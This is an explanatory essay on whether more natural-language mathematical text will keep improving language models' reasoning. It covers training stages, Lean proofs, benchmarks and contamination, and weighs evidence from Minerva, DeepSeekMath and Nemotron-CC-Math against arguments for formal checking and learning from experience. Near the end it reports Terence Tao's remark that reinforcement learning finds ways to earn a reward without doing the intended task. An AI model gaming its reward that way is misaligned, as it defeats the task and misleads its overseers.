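# Whether more natural-language mathematical data will substantially improve AI reasoning

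## Mathematical text, training stages and measures of reasoning

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. Its training text includes mathematics that people wrote for other people, such as textbooks, research papers, forum answers and worked solutions to exam problems. Researchers disagree about whether more of this material would make models substantially better at reasoning or whether further gains must come from elsewhere.

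The disagreement often conflates two questions. The first is whether a model needs mathematical text at all, which an experimenter can test by removing all of it from the training data. The second is whether a model already trained on a lot of mathematical text improves much with more. Answering yes to one does not settle the other, since a reader may learn a lot from a first algebra textbook and almost nothing from a fiftieth.

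### The training stages

A model reads text as tokens, units that are usually a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that really did come next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that this token becomes slightly more probable. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the quantity it pushes down is the loss:

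L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a solution contains the sentence "7 boxes of 8 pencils make 56 pencils". A model that gives "56" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at that token, and a model that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, which is better because it is lower. A model can predict "56" by multiplying 7 by 8 or by remembering the sentence, so researchers compute the pretraining loss on held-out text, which the model did not train on.

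Pretraining, the first and largest stage, applies this procedure to a vast body of text, most of it from the web. This text includes some mathematics, and developers can raise its share by searching for more. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) describes how the makers of DeepSeekMath, a model specialised in mathematics, combined automatic filters with human labelling to find good mathematical pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

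Mid-training is a later, smaller stage of the same next-token prediction, on text that developers have selected for quality. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define it as a phase that mixes specialised text, such as mathematics or code, with general text like that used in pretraining. They call training on specialised text alone continued pretraining, though some researchers use that name for mid-training as well. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) was pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 150 billion, partly because the pretraining text contained little mathematics and code. One recipe in the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the combined share of mathematics and code to about 70 per cent of the mix. The model produced by pretraining and any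 mid-training is called the base model.

A base model has been trained on plenty of mathematics but does not yet write orderly solutions on request. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers, which for mathematics are step-by-step solutions paired with problems. Yang and colleagues give the example of NuminaMath, which won a prize for solving competition problems in 2024. Its developers fine-tuned the base version of DeepSeekMath on 860,000 problems and solutions from high-school and competition mathematics, then on solutions that use short computer programs for the calculations.

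Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems and answers but no written solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. This requires very little human text, often just a question and a number, because the model generates the reasoning itself. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) reports that some solutions labelled correct by their final answer alone used flawed reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce such solutions too.

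So "training on more mathematics" may mean training on billions of tokens of web pages or on a few thousand questions with an answer key, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Natural-language and formal mathematics

Nearly all the material so far is natural-language mathematical text, which is mathematics written in words and symbols. A program can compare a final number with an answer key, but it cannot directly check the argument that led there. Formal mathematics is written in a language such as Lean, in which a program can check every step of a proof.

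A small theorem that Yang and colleagues use as their example says that adding any natural number n to zero gives n. It needs a proof because Lean defines addition by what happens on the right-hand side: a + 0 is a, and a + (b + 1) is (a + b) + 1. In words, the theorem and its proof might run:

> For every natural number n, 0 + n = n. For n = 0 this is immediate. If it is true for n, then 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1, so it is true for n + 1, and therefore for every n.

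And in Lean:

```lean
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus n)
```

The term `rfl` is a proof that the two sides are equal by definition. The last line takes the theorem for n and adds one to both sides. Lean would reject the file if either line contained a wrong step, whereas a wrong step in the prose version remains until a reader notices it. But Lean checks only the proof of the statement as written, so someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

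Autoformalization, the translation of natural-language mathematics into formal mathematics by machine, would turn the large stock of prose into something a program can check. The two versions above are about the same length, but a formal proof can be far longer than its prose version. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI-written proof about distances between points that took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The prose could cite a deep earlier theorem in a line, but the formal version had to derive it from the ground up because Lean's standard library, mathlib, did not contain it. Mathlib is still large, with 161,483 theorems by Yang and colleagues' count in late 2024.

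### Four ways of adding more

If a training run has 1 trillion tokens, 50 billion of them mathematical, a developer has at least four ways to train the model on 100 billion mathematical tokens instead. The rows below for repetition and synthetic text assume a longer run, but either could replace other text instead.

| Method | Mathematical tokens | Other tokens | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
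| Starting point | 50 billion | 950 billion | 1 trillion |
| Lengthen the run | 100 billion, all different | 950 billion | 1.05 trillion |
| Displace other text | 100 billion, all different | 900 billion | 1 trillion |
| Repeat the same text | 50 billion, read twice | 950 billion | 1.05 trillion |
| Add synthetic text | 50 billion human-written, 50 billion model-written | 950 billion | 1.05 trillion |

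Lengthening the run tests whether extra mathematics helps when no other training data is removed to make room for it. But the longer run also uses about 5 per cent more computation, and a model may improve simply because it trained for longer. A careful experimenter would therefore compare it with a run that adds 50 billion tokens of ordinary text instead.

In a fixed-budget comparison, mathematical text replaces other text while the total number of tokens stays constant, which tests whether a mathematical token is worth more than the one it replaces. Liu and colleagues compared a mix containing 12 per cent mathematics with a control trained on the same number of tokens of general web text alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares four mid-training mixtures at 10 billion tokens each. A null result is ambiguous, because the mathematics may have helped as much as losing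 the other text hurt.

Repeating text in training leaves the number of unique tokens at 50 billion, because each is counted only once. Training on repeated text shows how much a model can still learn from text it has already read, which is important if developers are running short of new text.

Synthetic mathematical text is text that a model wrote or rewrote. Its use raises the question of whether machine output can replace human writing. When the model that generates the text is stronger than the model trained on it, any gain may come from the stronger model's ability, and would then be weak evidence that more text helps.

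These questions can have different answers. For example, someone who expects little improvement from training a model on the same papers again may still expect a lot from training it on new ones.

### The tests

Most tests of mathematical reasoning require a final answer that a program can check. A test is saturated once the best models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them.

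GSM8K (Cobbe and colleagues) has 8,500 school word problems, such as working out how many sodas are left after a party. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and at five difficulty levels. Both were already largely saturated by the time of *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025).

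The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for strong high-school students, has two papers of 15 problems each year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. It is also saturated. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reproduces scores of 100 per cent on the 2026 papers for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, neither of which is its maker's newest model.

*OlympiadBench* (2024) collects 8,476 olympiad-level mathematics and physics problems in two languages, more than half of them with images. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), benchmarks made of text-only, easily graded problems that experts solve in hours are obsolete as tests of the best models. OlympiadBench's text-only mathematics problems closely fit that description.

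FrontierMath problems are much more advanced. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The set has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 harder ones in Tier 4, nearly all unpublished, and the model submits a short program that returns its answer. A mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4 recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each answer had to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more, which rules out lucky guesses. Tier 4 is now saturated as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 97.6 per cent, equivalent to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems.

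Written proofs are harder to mark. For olympiads that ask for proofs, Balunovic and colleagues had experts draw up a marking scheme and two judges grade each anonymous solution. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) retired the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad along with their other competition tests, citing saturation and contamination. At research level, thirty reviewers met in October for First Proof (2026) to grade proofs of ten problems. The best system got nine right, although the reviewers still complained about exposition and citations. Tests that demand a formal proof leave more room for improvement. On ArXivLean, which takes its theorems from recent papers, the best score that Dekoninck and colleagues list is 47.2 per cent.

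Older tests such as GSM8K are still useful for studying training data, even though the strongest models have saturated them. Experiments on training data mostly use small models, because training many large ones costs too much, and a small model can still fail a good part of GSM8K. Since a test's difficulty depends on the model, a "reasoning gap", the shortfall between a model's performance and the reasoning a test requires, is meaningful only for a specific model and test.

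### Reading the scores

Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems that it solves in a single attempt, and evaluators usually average it over several tries: the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) uses eight. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a given problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

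1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so pass@1 and pass@128 can differ widely. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) report both in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. A rise in pass@1 alone suggests that the model has become more reliable at what it could already do, and they take a rise in pass@128 as a sign of new ability. They also require the intermediate steps to be right. This is a sensible precaution because on AIME, where each problem has a thousand possible answers, 128 random guesses would include the correct one about 12 per cent of the time.

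Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data. Balunovic and colleagues also count cases where developers use the test itself to choose between versions of a model, and they found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. Contamination makes it especially hard to tell whether more mathematical text improves reasoning. Old competition problems are common on the mathematical web, so a developer who adds more of this text may also add test problems, which raises the score whether or not reasoning improves. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using problems that appeared after the model did or by keeping problems private, though outsiders cannot check results on private problems.

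Reports of gains also mix percentage points with relative percentages. A model whose score rises from 20 to 30 per cent has gained 10 percentage points, or 50 per cent in relative terms. One that rises from 90 to 95 per cent has gained 5 points, or under 6 per cent in relative terms, but makes half as many mistakes. A reported improvement of 50 per cent could also be a rise from 2 to 3 per cent.

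Scores on small tests are noisy. Balunovic and colleagues estimate the variance of a score as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the model's accuracy and N the number of answers. For 30 AIME problems with four attempts each, a model that scores 50 per cent has a standard error of about 4.6 points. That is probably too low, since repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent. A 3-point advantage for one training mixture over another on a single year's AIME is therefore weak evidence that the mixture is better.

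### The main views

Some researchers expect models' reasoning to keep improving as they train on more natural-language mathematical text. Others prioritize selection over volume and look for further gains from text that is cleaner, harder or closer to the reasoning they want. A third group thinks that training on such text has already produced most of the gains it can, and that the rest must come from practice with feedback, above all reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yang and colleagues argue that advanced mathematics offers too little text and too few answers that a program can check, and that formal mathematics is therefore indispensable alongside natural-language text.

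## The case that more mathematical text will keep improving reasoning

Since 2021, models have repeatedly scored higher on mathematical tests after training on more natural-language mathematical text. Researchers who expect this to continue rely on that record, which begins with a failed forecast.

### A pessimistic forecast

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* introduced a benchmark of competition problems in March 2021. The best model scored 6.9 per cent, while a computer science PhD student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40 per cent on a sample of 20 problems. The paper estimated how large a model would have to be to reach 40 per cent by extending a trend line. Its models' scores rose from 5.4 per cent at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9 per cent at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining the remaining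 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, or roughly 10³⁵ parameters. The paper called this impractical and concluded that the field needed new algorithms.

The same paper contained a more hopeful result. Its researchers assembled 23 gigabytes of practice material, consisting of over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million problems they generated with algebra software. A small model pretrained on this material scored about the same as a model 130 times larger that had not seen it. Both scored only a little over 5 per cent and came from different model families, so the comparison is rough. Adding questions and answers from the forum Math StackExchange did not help. Still, the result suggested that mathematical data might improve performance where increasing model size had not.

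Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, tried this on a much larger scale fifteen months later. They built the Minerva models by further training three sizes of PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model, on a mix that was 95 per cent mathematical and scientific text. This text came to 38.5 billion tokens, 17.5 billion from web pages with formulas and 21 billion from papers on the preprint server arXiv. Standard cleaning programs often delete mathematical notation, so the team wrote a process that kept it.

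| Parameters | Further training (tokens) | MATH, PaLM | MATH, Minerva | GSM8K, PaLM | GSM8K, Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 164 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 56.5% | 58.8% |

On MATH, the middle-sized Minerva scored three times as high as a PaLM almost nine times its size. With majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer, it reached 43.4 per cent. The forecast of the model size needed to pass 40 per cent was too high by about 24 orders of magnitude. Minerva kept PaLM's architecture and used no outside tools, although Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model, noted a common belief that such problems would require new architectures, outside tools or even "a more profound paradigm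 shift".

The forecasters were partly right about algorithms, since majority voting and prompting with worked examples are methods rather than data. In 2021, having a model write out a solution before answering had lowered its score. But the single-answer gains in the table do not depend on voting, and on MATH they are large at every model size.

Memorising test problems could also have produced such gains. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had answered correctly and on which its attempts agreed most, searched the training web pages for similar text and read the 250 closest matches. None contained the problems. They also modified 20 problems by rewording them or changing the numbers, and the model was not clearly more accurate on the originals.

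Minerva had also trained for longer than PaLM. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later controlled for this with a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Another 400 billion tokens of general text raised the model's MATH score from 3.0 to 3.2 per cent, and a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics raised it to 14.4 per cent. At least for small models, the mathematics, rather than the longer training, made the difference.

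The weakest result in the table is the largest model's gain of 2.3 points on GSM8K. This could mean that large models have less to learn from such text, but this model also had the least further training, which covered less than two-thirds of the mathematical material.

### A larger corpus from the web

If 38.5 billion tokens could do this much, the obvious next step was to find more. Shao and colleagues built a corpus of 120 billion tokens from Common Crawl, almost seven times the size of Minerva's web portion. They collected it in rounds:

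1. They trained a small, fast classifier to tell mathematical pages from others, using 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, an existing mathematical collection, and 500,000 ordinary pages.
2. They ran the classifier over 40 billion web pages, ranked the results by score and kept the top 40 billion tokens.
3. They looked for websites where the classifier had already picked out more than a tenth of the pages. People then marked the parts of those sites that held mathematics.
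4. They added the pages that the classifier had missed there to its training examples, retrained it and searched again.

The third step matters because a classifier trained on one collection mostly finds pages that resemble that collection. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages. They stopped there because nearly 98 per cent of the last round's material had already turned up in the third round. They also removed any passage that shared a run of ten words with a test problem.

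To compare their corpus with earlier ones, they trained a separate copy of the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on each for 150 billion tokens. Because the training length was fixed, copies trained on smaller corpora went through the same text many times.

| Corpus | Unique tokens | Average passes | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematical training | none | none | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion | 11 | 8.9% | 11.5% |
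| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 billion | 2.9 | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeekMath | 120.2 billion | 1.2 | 13.6% | 23.8% |

The scores rise with the number of unique tokens, as this view predicts, and the rise does not slow down. Between OpenWebMath and Proof-Pile-2, each doubling of unique tokens goes with about 1.2 more points on MATH, and between Proof-Pile-2 and DeepSeekMath with about 2 points. (A fourth corpus, made up mostly of research papers, barely helped at all.)

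The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 500 billion tokens, 56 per cent of them from the new corpus. It scored 36.2 per cent on MATH, against 33.6 per cent for the 540-billion-parameter Minerva, though Minerva did better on university-level science problems, by 17.6 to 15.4 per cent. The smaller model was trained on about eleven times as much mathematical text, so supporters can fairly say the result suggests that text can make up for size. However, the team started from a model trained on computer code, which already scored 12.5 per cent on MATH, and kept code in the training data throughout.

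### Separating size from quality

The corpora in that comparison differ in content as well as size. Proof-Pile-2 adds 28 billion tokens of research papers and about 10 billion of mathematical code to OpenWebMath. The increase from 8.9 to 11.2 per cent therefore came from adding different material rather than more web pages of the same kind. The DeepSeekMath corpus was selected with a different filter and includes a lot of Chinese text.

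Shao and colleagues argue that both the size and the quality of their corpus contributed. The model trained on it was already ahead after 50 billion tokens, about one full pass through Proof-Pile-2. Repetition had hardly begun to hurt the Proof-Pile-2 model by then, so they infer that their pages were better on average. Later in training, scores on the smaller corpora levelled off while theirs kept rising, which they attribute to size. This reading of the curves is sensible, but it mainly shows that training suffers when fresh text runs out. It leaves open how much a model trained on 120 billion good tokens would gain from another 120 billion.

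Their other experiments come closer to isolating size. Some used an earlier, 89-billion-token version of the corpus, from the second round of collection, with the same model and the same 150 billion tokens of training. The model trained on that version scored 13.1 per cent on MATH and 20.5 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 13.6 and 23.8 per cent for the full corpus. With a third more text, then, scores were half a point higher on MATH, which could easily be noise, and 3.3 points higher on GSM8K, about twice the standard error of the difference. The quality of the text may also have changed, because the later rounds used a better classifier. A cleaner test would train one model on random samples of different sizes from a single corpus.

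### Worked solutions by the million

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make the boldest statement of this view in *Skywork-Math*, writing that the data scaling law for mathematical reasoning is "far from being saturated". However, their evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on synthetic text, not pretraining on web pages. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to write 2.5 million problems with solutions from seed problems in existing sets, and fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on them. The best model, based on the general-purpose model Mistral, scored 51.2 per cent on MATH and 83.9 per cent on GSM8K, although none of the seed problems came from GSM8K.

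The gains began to level off as the dataset approached 2.1 million examples, and resumed only after the team added 400,000 harder problems. These raised the Mistral-based model's accuracy on the hardest of MATH's five levels from 21.5 to 25.1 per cent. The other two models slipped slightly at that level but improved on the middle levels.

One of the three models started from DeepSeekMath's base model, which had been trained on a 120-billion-token corpus. After fine-tuning on 7,500 examples, it solved 37.8 per cent of mid-level problems, against 15.1 per cent for the Mistral-based model. By 2.5 million examples, the Mistral-based model had overtaken it. Zeng and colleagues call this "diminishing returns from continual pre-training", and it weakens the case for collecting more web text. A supporter might reply that the 2.5 million worked solutions are also natural-language mathematical text,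 and that adding more of them did help.

That reply is only partly convincing, because a stronger model, GPT-4, wrote the solutions. GPT-4 scored about 50 per cent on MATH, close to the best student model's final score. The curve may therefore show small models catching up with their teacher, and it cannot show what happens without a stronger teacher to imitate. The teacher's mistakes seem to have done little harm. The team estimates that about half of the examples may contain errors, yet scores still rose as the team added more examples.

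### Recovering lost equations

A lot of mathematical text on the web never reaches a model in readable form. Web pages store formulas in many ways, including images and several kinds of code. The programs that reduce a page to plain text often delete or garble these formulas, and a worked solution without its equations is not much use for training.

In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) set out to recover this material. They took page addresses from four public mathematical collections and fetched the original versions of 230 million pages from Common Crawl. They ran each page through Lynx, a text-only web browser, which lays out the page as a reader would see it and keeps formulas and code in place. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model, then removed menus and other clutter and rewrote every formula in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians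 use. A classifier graded the pages on a five-point scale. Pages graded 3 or higher came to 133 billion tokens, and those graded 4 or higher to 52 billion. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

The team tested the corpus on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 9 trillion tokens, some of them mathematical. They continued its training, keeping mathematics at 30 per cent of the mix and changing only the corpus it came from.

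| Length of run | Mathematical corpus | Unique tokens | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | OpenWebMath | 14.7 billion | 29.2% | 71.4% |
| 100 billion | MegaMath-Pro | 15.1 billion | 34.0% | 73.5% |
| 100 billion | FineMath-4+ | 9.6 billion | 35.8% | 76.0% |
| 100 billion | Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ | 52.3 billion | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| 300 billion | OpenWebMath | 14.7 billion | 34.2% | 76.4% |
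| 300 billion | MegaMath-Web | 263.9 billion | 31.6% | 78.2% |
| 300 billion | FineMath-3+ | 34 billion | 34.6% | 79.5% |
| 300 billion | Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 133.3 billion | 44.2% | 80.1% |

On MATH, the new corpus beats FineMath-4+ by 4.8 points in the shorter run and MegaMath-Web by 12.6 points in the longer one, which are the two ends of the advertised range of gains. Its lead over the next-best corpus in the longer run is 9.6 points. On GSM8K, it beats the next-best corpus by less than a point in both runs.

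These improvements on MATH are large, but they are stronger evidence that better data helps than that more data does. In its group, the model trained on the largest corpus, MegaMath-Web, scored lowest on MATH, below a model trained for about six passes over a collection one-eighteenth the size. In the longer run, each model trained on only about 90 billion mathematical tokens, too few to cover all of the new corpus. Every run included mathematics, so the margins compare one mathematical corpus with another.

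Part of the gain might also have come from Phi-4, since a capable model could add something of its own when it rewrites a page. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried other models for the cleaning step on a sample of 7 million pages. Text cleaned by DeepSeek-V3, which is almost fifty times larger than Phi-4, led to a score of 36.6 per cent on MATH, while Phi-4's text led to 40.6 per cent. If the cleaner's ability were the main cause of the gain, the larger model's text should probably have led to a higher score.

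Better extraction got much more out of web pages that other teams had already collected, which is encouraging for supporters of more text. The supply of mathematical web pages is finite, but past corpora had not used it up.

### Why prose might suit language models

Some researchers think that prose also suits language models better than formal mathematics does. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026) gives several reasons. Pretraining text is already full of textbooks, lecture notes and forum answers, so a model has seen the usual patterns of mathematical argument many times. In prose, a writer can skip a step with "clearly", and a slip in one line rarely makes the rest useless. A formal proof fails entirely if a single step is wrong, and the checker's output gives little indication of how to fix it. Formal proofs are also often 5 to 10 times the length of the prose,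 and a model has to stay consistent throughout.

Translating advanced mathematics into a formal language by hand is very slow. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* cites the computer scientist Christian Szegedy's view that this makes work on formal provers alone an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning. On this view, even a system meant to produce formal proofs has to learn from mathematics as people write it. Dyer and Gur-Ari add that prose covers a wide range of problems that may be hard to formalise.

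An experiment that Asperti and colleagues describe gives this view some support. A language model turned prose proofs into outlines in Isabelle, a formal language similar to Lean, and automated provers filled in the details. With prose proofs written by people, this method solved 39.9 per cent of 244 competition problems, compared with 20.9 per cent for an automated prover without outlines. With proofs written by Minerva, a model trained on prose, it solved 38.9 per cent. Minerva's proofs therefore guided formal proof almost as well as human ones, at least on problems of this level.

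The argument has limits. Asperti and colleagues accept that the same tolerance lets models write plausible arguments with unjustified steps, and that a proof checker gives reliable feedback on a large scale. The enormous Lean proof that Epoch AI described also weakens their point about length. The claim about pretraining is stronger, since there is far more mathematical prose than formal mathematics to learn from.

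### Frontier models and hard proofs

The experiments since Minerva all used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A model that fails most of MATH can still learn many standard techniques from web pages, but there may be little new in them for a model that has nearly solved it. The 540-billion-parameter Minerva is the only large model covered here, and its results were mixed, with a big gain on MATH and a small one on GSM8K.

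The studies behind this case relied mainly on GSM8K and MATH, but harder tests with final answers exist. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries, on which Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 78.4 per cent and GPT-5 69.3 per cent. Comparing training corpora on problems like these could show whether extra text still helps a strong model.

Final answers are also a poor guide to whether a proof is sound, especially on hard problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues read Minerva's solutions to 100 MATH problems and estimated that 8 per cent of its correct answers relied on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30 per cent at the hardest level.

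Shao and colleagues tested formal proof, and the gain was small. After mathematical training, their 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 12.5 to 36.2 per cent on MATH, but only from 21.7 to 24.6 per cent on olympiad-level problems that required a proof in Isabelle. The second gain is about seven problems out of 244, which could be chance. The model also received a prose proof of each problem, so the test measured its ability to translate proofs more than to find them.

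## The case that more mathematical text will not be enough

Nearly all the gains described so far were on school and competition problems. Skeptical researchers mostly accept those gains but doubt that more text of the same kind will enable models to do advanced mathematics and produce new results.

### Too little text in advanced mathematics

In December 2024, Yang and colleagues observed that models trained on prose had succeeded mostly at high-school mathematics, up to about the level of AIME. They called this training the informal approach and asked how far it could go. Their main example was NuminaMath, the fine-tuned model that won the first AIMO Progress Prize, a contest for AI systems, in July 2024. It solved 29 of 50 new problems of intermediate high-school difficulty. The problems stayed private until the contest, so contamination is unlikely to explain the result.

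Yang and colleagues attribute each part of this success to data, from the well-chosen web pages behind DeepSeekMath's base model, which all the top contestants used, to the two sets of worked solutions on which the developers then fine-tuned NuminaMath. The NuminaMath team summed up its work as "Good data is all you need". If so, the approach should struggle wherever good data is hard to get. The argument runs as follows:

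1. Training on prose works where people can cheaply collect many good problems and solutions.
2. They can do this for school mathematics. In advanced mathematics good data is scarce, and experts cannot annotate enough of it by hand.
3. Research is harder still, because a novel problem by definition has little closely related training data.
4. Scaling up training on prose will therefore not be enough for advanced or original mathematics.

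The contest is weak evidence of how much the data mattered. The top teams used the same base model, so there is no way to tell from their results how a model pretrained on different text would have done. The comparisons between training corpora are better evidence on that.

The mathematician Daniel Litt has offered some informal support for the claim about scarcity. He told Epoch AI, when the best models were at about the level of olympiad problems, that they were better than him at proving inequalities but weak in algebraic geometry. Asked for a proof in algebraic geometry, a model would mostly look for something close in the literature and add a step or two. Litt guessed that far more data exists on inequalities and that more is easier to generate. He also said that code might explain the difference, because a model can write code to search for a counterexample to an inequality, but code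 doesn't help with many questions in algebraic geometry. The scarcity argument would lose its main support if models did equally well in fields with a lot of text and fields with very little, after allowing for difficulty and the usefulness of code.

The claim about novelty is weaker than it looks, because existing methods may solve a new problem. In *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the Fields medallist Terence Tao estimated that even in papers for top journals, existing methods usually deal with about 80 per cent of the problem and the rest needs a new technique. By early 2026, AI had helped to solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, and about 600 were still open. Almost all of the problems AI helped to solve had practically no literature, and a typical solution combined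 an obscure technique with another known result, so the models had not needed to read a solution to a similar problem.

New concepts are a harder case. Litt's example is Gestalten, a new kind of space that the mathematician Peter Scholze is developing. A model can look up Scholze's paper, but Litt thinks it cannot become familiar with these spaces by playing with examples over time, as a mathematician would, so learning the concept properly requires training a new model. More text about older mathematics would not remove that requirement.

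### Proofs that a program cannot mark

Yang and colleagues have a second argument, which would hold even if advanced text were plentiful. They note that almost all AIME problems have numerical answers, while none of the seven famous Millennium Prize Problems do. Advanced mathematics mostly requires proofs, and no program can check a prose proof directly. Human experts are slow and sometimes disagree, as they have over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory. Language models make checking harder because they can write invalid steps that look convincing. Developers therefore have no reliable way to reward a model for a good proof, or even to tell whether it is improving.

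A model can learn from prose that nobody has checked, as Minerva and DeepSeekMath did, but it lacks dependable feedback on its own attempts. In a 2025 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Hardest Problems in Mathematics, Physics & the Future of AI*, Tao explained that people cannot provide this feedback because reinforcement learning may need billions of attempts, and nobody can hire enough mathematicians to grade them. First Proof needed thirty reviewers for ten problems.

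Yang and colleagues conclude that formal systems are indispensable. A proof checker can mark every attempt automatically, and a model can then train on its own verified proofs, which eases the shortage of data. They compare this to board games, where programs improved by playing within fixed rules. But they warn that mathematics may be much harder than Go because its possible positions and moves are infinite. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

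They also describe formal mathematics as complementary to prose. A model might reason in words, translate its argument into Lean and have the checker confirm it. So "indispensable" here means that prose needs to be combined with formal mathematics, and such a model could still benefit from more natural-language mathematical text.

The argument's weak point is its premise that only a formal system can check proofs well enough. Models in 2024 had a mixed record at checking their own work, but that finding may not hold for later models. A model that judged prose proofs accurately enough to train another model on advanced mathematics would count against the premise. More computation at answer time might also help. OpenAI's o1 had just shown that a model could do better by reasoning at length before answering, and a system might also search through many attempts and use a second model to judge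 them. Yang and colleagues called the value of this extra computation for advanced mathematics an open question. Models have since solved research problems, so the argument now depends on how they learned to do so.

In *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (OpenAI, 2026), a conversation held in March, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen said the company stayed with prose because it wanted reasoning that carried over to fields such as biology, where even what counts as a breakthrough is vague. He also thought that prose made a model less likely to fall back on a fixed set of known techniques. These are good reasons to want a model that reasons in prose, but they do not show how to grade its proofs.

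Formal checkers have a weakness too. Tao told Patel that they must have no loopholes, because reinforcement learning is very good at finding ways to earn a reward without doing the intended task.

### Learning from experience

The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make a broader argument that covers mathematics, coding and science. Both are leading figures in reinforcement learning. Their premises are:

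- Most of the human-made data that could still improve a strong system has already gone into training or soon will.
- Progress that depends only on imitating such data is slowing.
- New theorems lie beyond what people currently understand, so existing data cannot contain them.
- Any fixed method of producing synthetic data will soon fall behind the system that learns from it.

They conclude that AI needs data that improves as the system does, and that it can get such data by learning from its own attempts, which they call experience. Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They add that DeepSeek had success with mathematics written in prose by rewarding a model for good results instead of showing it how to solve each problem.

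Their point about synthetic data fits what Zeng and colleagues found. The best small model in that study, trained on worked solutions written by a fixed teacher model, GPT-4, only matched GPT-4 on the MATH benchmark.

Behind this argument is the success of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying human games. It learned in a loop:

1. A neural network that knows only the rules plays against itself, at first almost at random.
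2. Before each move, a search looks ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The game ends, and the rules determine the result.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its moves are closer to those the search chose, and its estimate of who is winning is closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network plays the next game, so its opponent improves as well.

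AlphaZero learned chess and Go without studying human games, yet it surpassed every human player and found strategies that changed how people play. Perhaps a program could similarly surpass mathematicians without learning from human proofs.

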